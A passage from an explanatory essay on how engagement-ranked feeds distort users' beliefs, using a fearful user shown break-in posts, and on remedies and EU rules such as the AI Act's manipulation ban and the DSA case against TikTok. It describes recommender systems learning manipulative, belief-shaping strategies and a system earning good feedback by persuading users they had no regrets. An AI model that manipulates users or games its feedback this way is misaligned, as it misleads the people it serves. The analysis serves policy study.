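| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
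| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider right | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Under the last objective, the system may influence a person only if every possible version of that person would consider the influence at least as good as having no system. Calm Denise wants no posts about break-ins and frightened Denise wants as many as possible, so hardly any feed could satisfy both.

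The privileged objective looks more promising for beliefs about danger than for tastes. Denise may be frightened and want twenty posts a day about break-ins only because she thinks burglary is four times as common as it is. Designers could give priority to what she would want if she knew the true rate, which is easier to defend than deciding what she ought to enjoy. They would still have to guess what she would want, and two people who agree on the burglary rate can reasonably differ about how much to worry.

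### Asking users what they want

Some remedies change what the system ranks by, or what people see beside the ranking, and don't require a theory of how people change. One is to rank by what users say they value instead of by how long they spend on each post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, explored this by reordering posts according to users' stated preferences. The reordered feed contained less anger and less hostility to political opponents, but possibly more of what users already agreed with. Stated preferences also depend on beliefs, so Denise may sincerely ask for more crime alerts because she is frightened.

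Users might give better judgements if asked later. Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested on long-term outcomes, such as less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. They acknowledge that these outcomes take time to appear and are hard to link to any one reply, so training drifts back towards what can be measured quickly. A system trained on users' later judgements would also face the problem with final reward, because it could earn a good judgement by persuading people that they had no regrets.

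### Controls, base rates and other sources

Controls that users must operate themselves have worked poorly so far. According to Martin, European Commission officials found that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. These findings are preliminary, TikTok can contest them, and the officials have kept their testing methods secret. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok, in its own risk report, measures such tools by how many people use them, not by whether they change what people see.

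Denise's clicks couldn't steer her feed towards break-ins if the feed didn't use a profile of her. But she might also have to unfollow the accounts the ranking introduced her to, if Gauthier and colleagues are right about why switching off X's ranking had no clear effect.

Apps could also show base rates, for instance by adding to each burglary alert the number of burglaries per 1,000 homes in the area and whether that number is rising. Experiments on related errors suggest this could help. In Enke's laboratory, a one-line hint reduced selection neglect. In another experiment, learning the true number of toxic Reddit users improved people's mood, though not their trust in others. Neither tested a label that people see every day and might soon stop reading. It might help more if the app also disclosed its own slant so that Denise could correct for it, for example by stating that it is 20 times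 as likely to show a violent event as any other.

Independent sources help if they have a different slant, as Italy's new television channels did. The city's crime statistics would probably help Denise more than another app that ranks by engagement.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The most directly relevant law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

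The article covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble says that a company need not intend the harm. The word "purposefully" may therefore not exclude a strategy that no designer intended. The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and include systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and it is unclear whether a court would consider a slanted selection of true posts manipulative or deceptive.

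The harm threshold is the bigger obstacle. A false belief doesn't meet it unless the belief leads to a decision. If Denise buys a second lock she doesn't need, the harm is probably too small. If she stops going out, the harm might be significant, but someone would have to show that the feed caused it. A slight increase in fear among millions of people could easily fall outside the ban, because no single person suffers much.

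Enforcement has barely begun. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors. No authority appears to have used the manipulation ban against a ranked feed.

### The Digital Services Act and the TikTok case

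The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to unintended strategies, because it makes the largest platforms responsible for the risks their systems create, whether or not a designer intended them. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to such risks, and Article 35 requires effective measures to reduce them. Article 38 also requires the platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

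In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken Articles 34 and 35. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of them. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. According to Martin, officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

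The same reasoning could apply to a feed of true break-in reports, since the harm alleged in the TikTok case comes from repetition and not from any single video. The harms alleged there are more obvious, though, and a regulator would still have to show that inflated fear of crime is a risk the Act covers, such as harm to mental well-being. The duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which would exclude most neighbourhood and companion apps.

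Isola's analysis of TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can comply on paper. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. It cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed as evidence that the remaining risk is medium, but dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

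Two other cases concern features that keep people on an app, whatever it shows them. In February 2026, the Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll in preliminary findings, which TikTok called "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). If it confirms the findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

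### Proposed laws

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because this rule would change the reward itself, it could weaken a belief-shaping strategy even if nobody had noticed it. But it would protect only children, and a platform might comply by adding one minor signal to a formula still based mostly on engagement.

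The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban some manipulative designs and add nearly twenty new duties to consumer law. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Letting people switch off autoplay, for instance, would limit how long they watch without changing which posts the system chooses.

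None of these laws protects Denise, who lives in Ohio, unless companies change their products worldwide. TikTok recently reached a settlement in Alabama, but Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their case.
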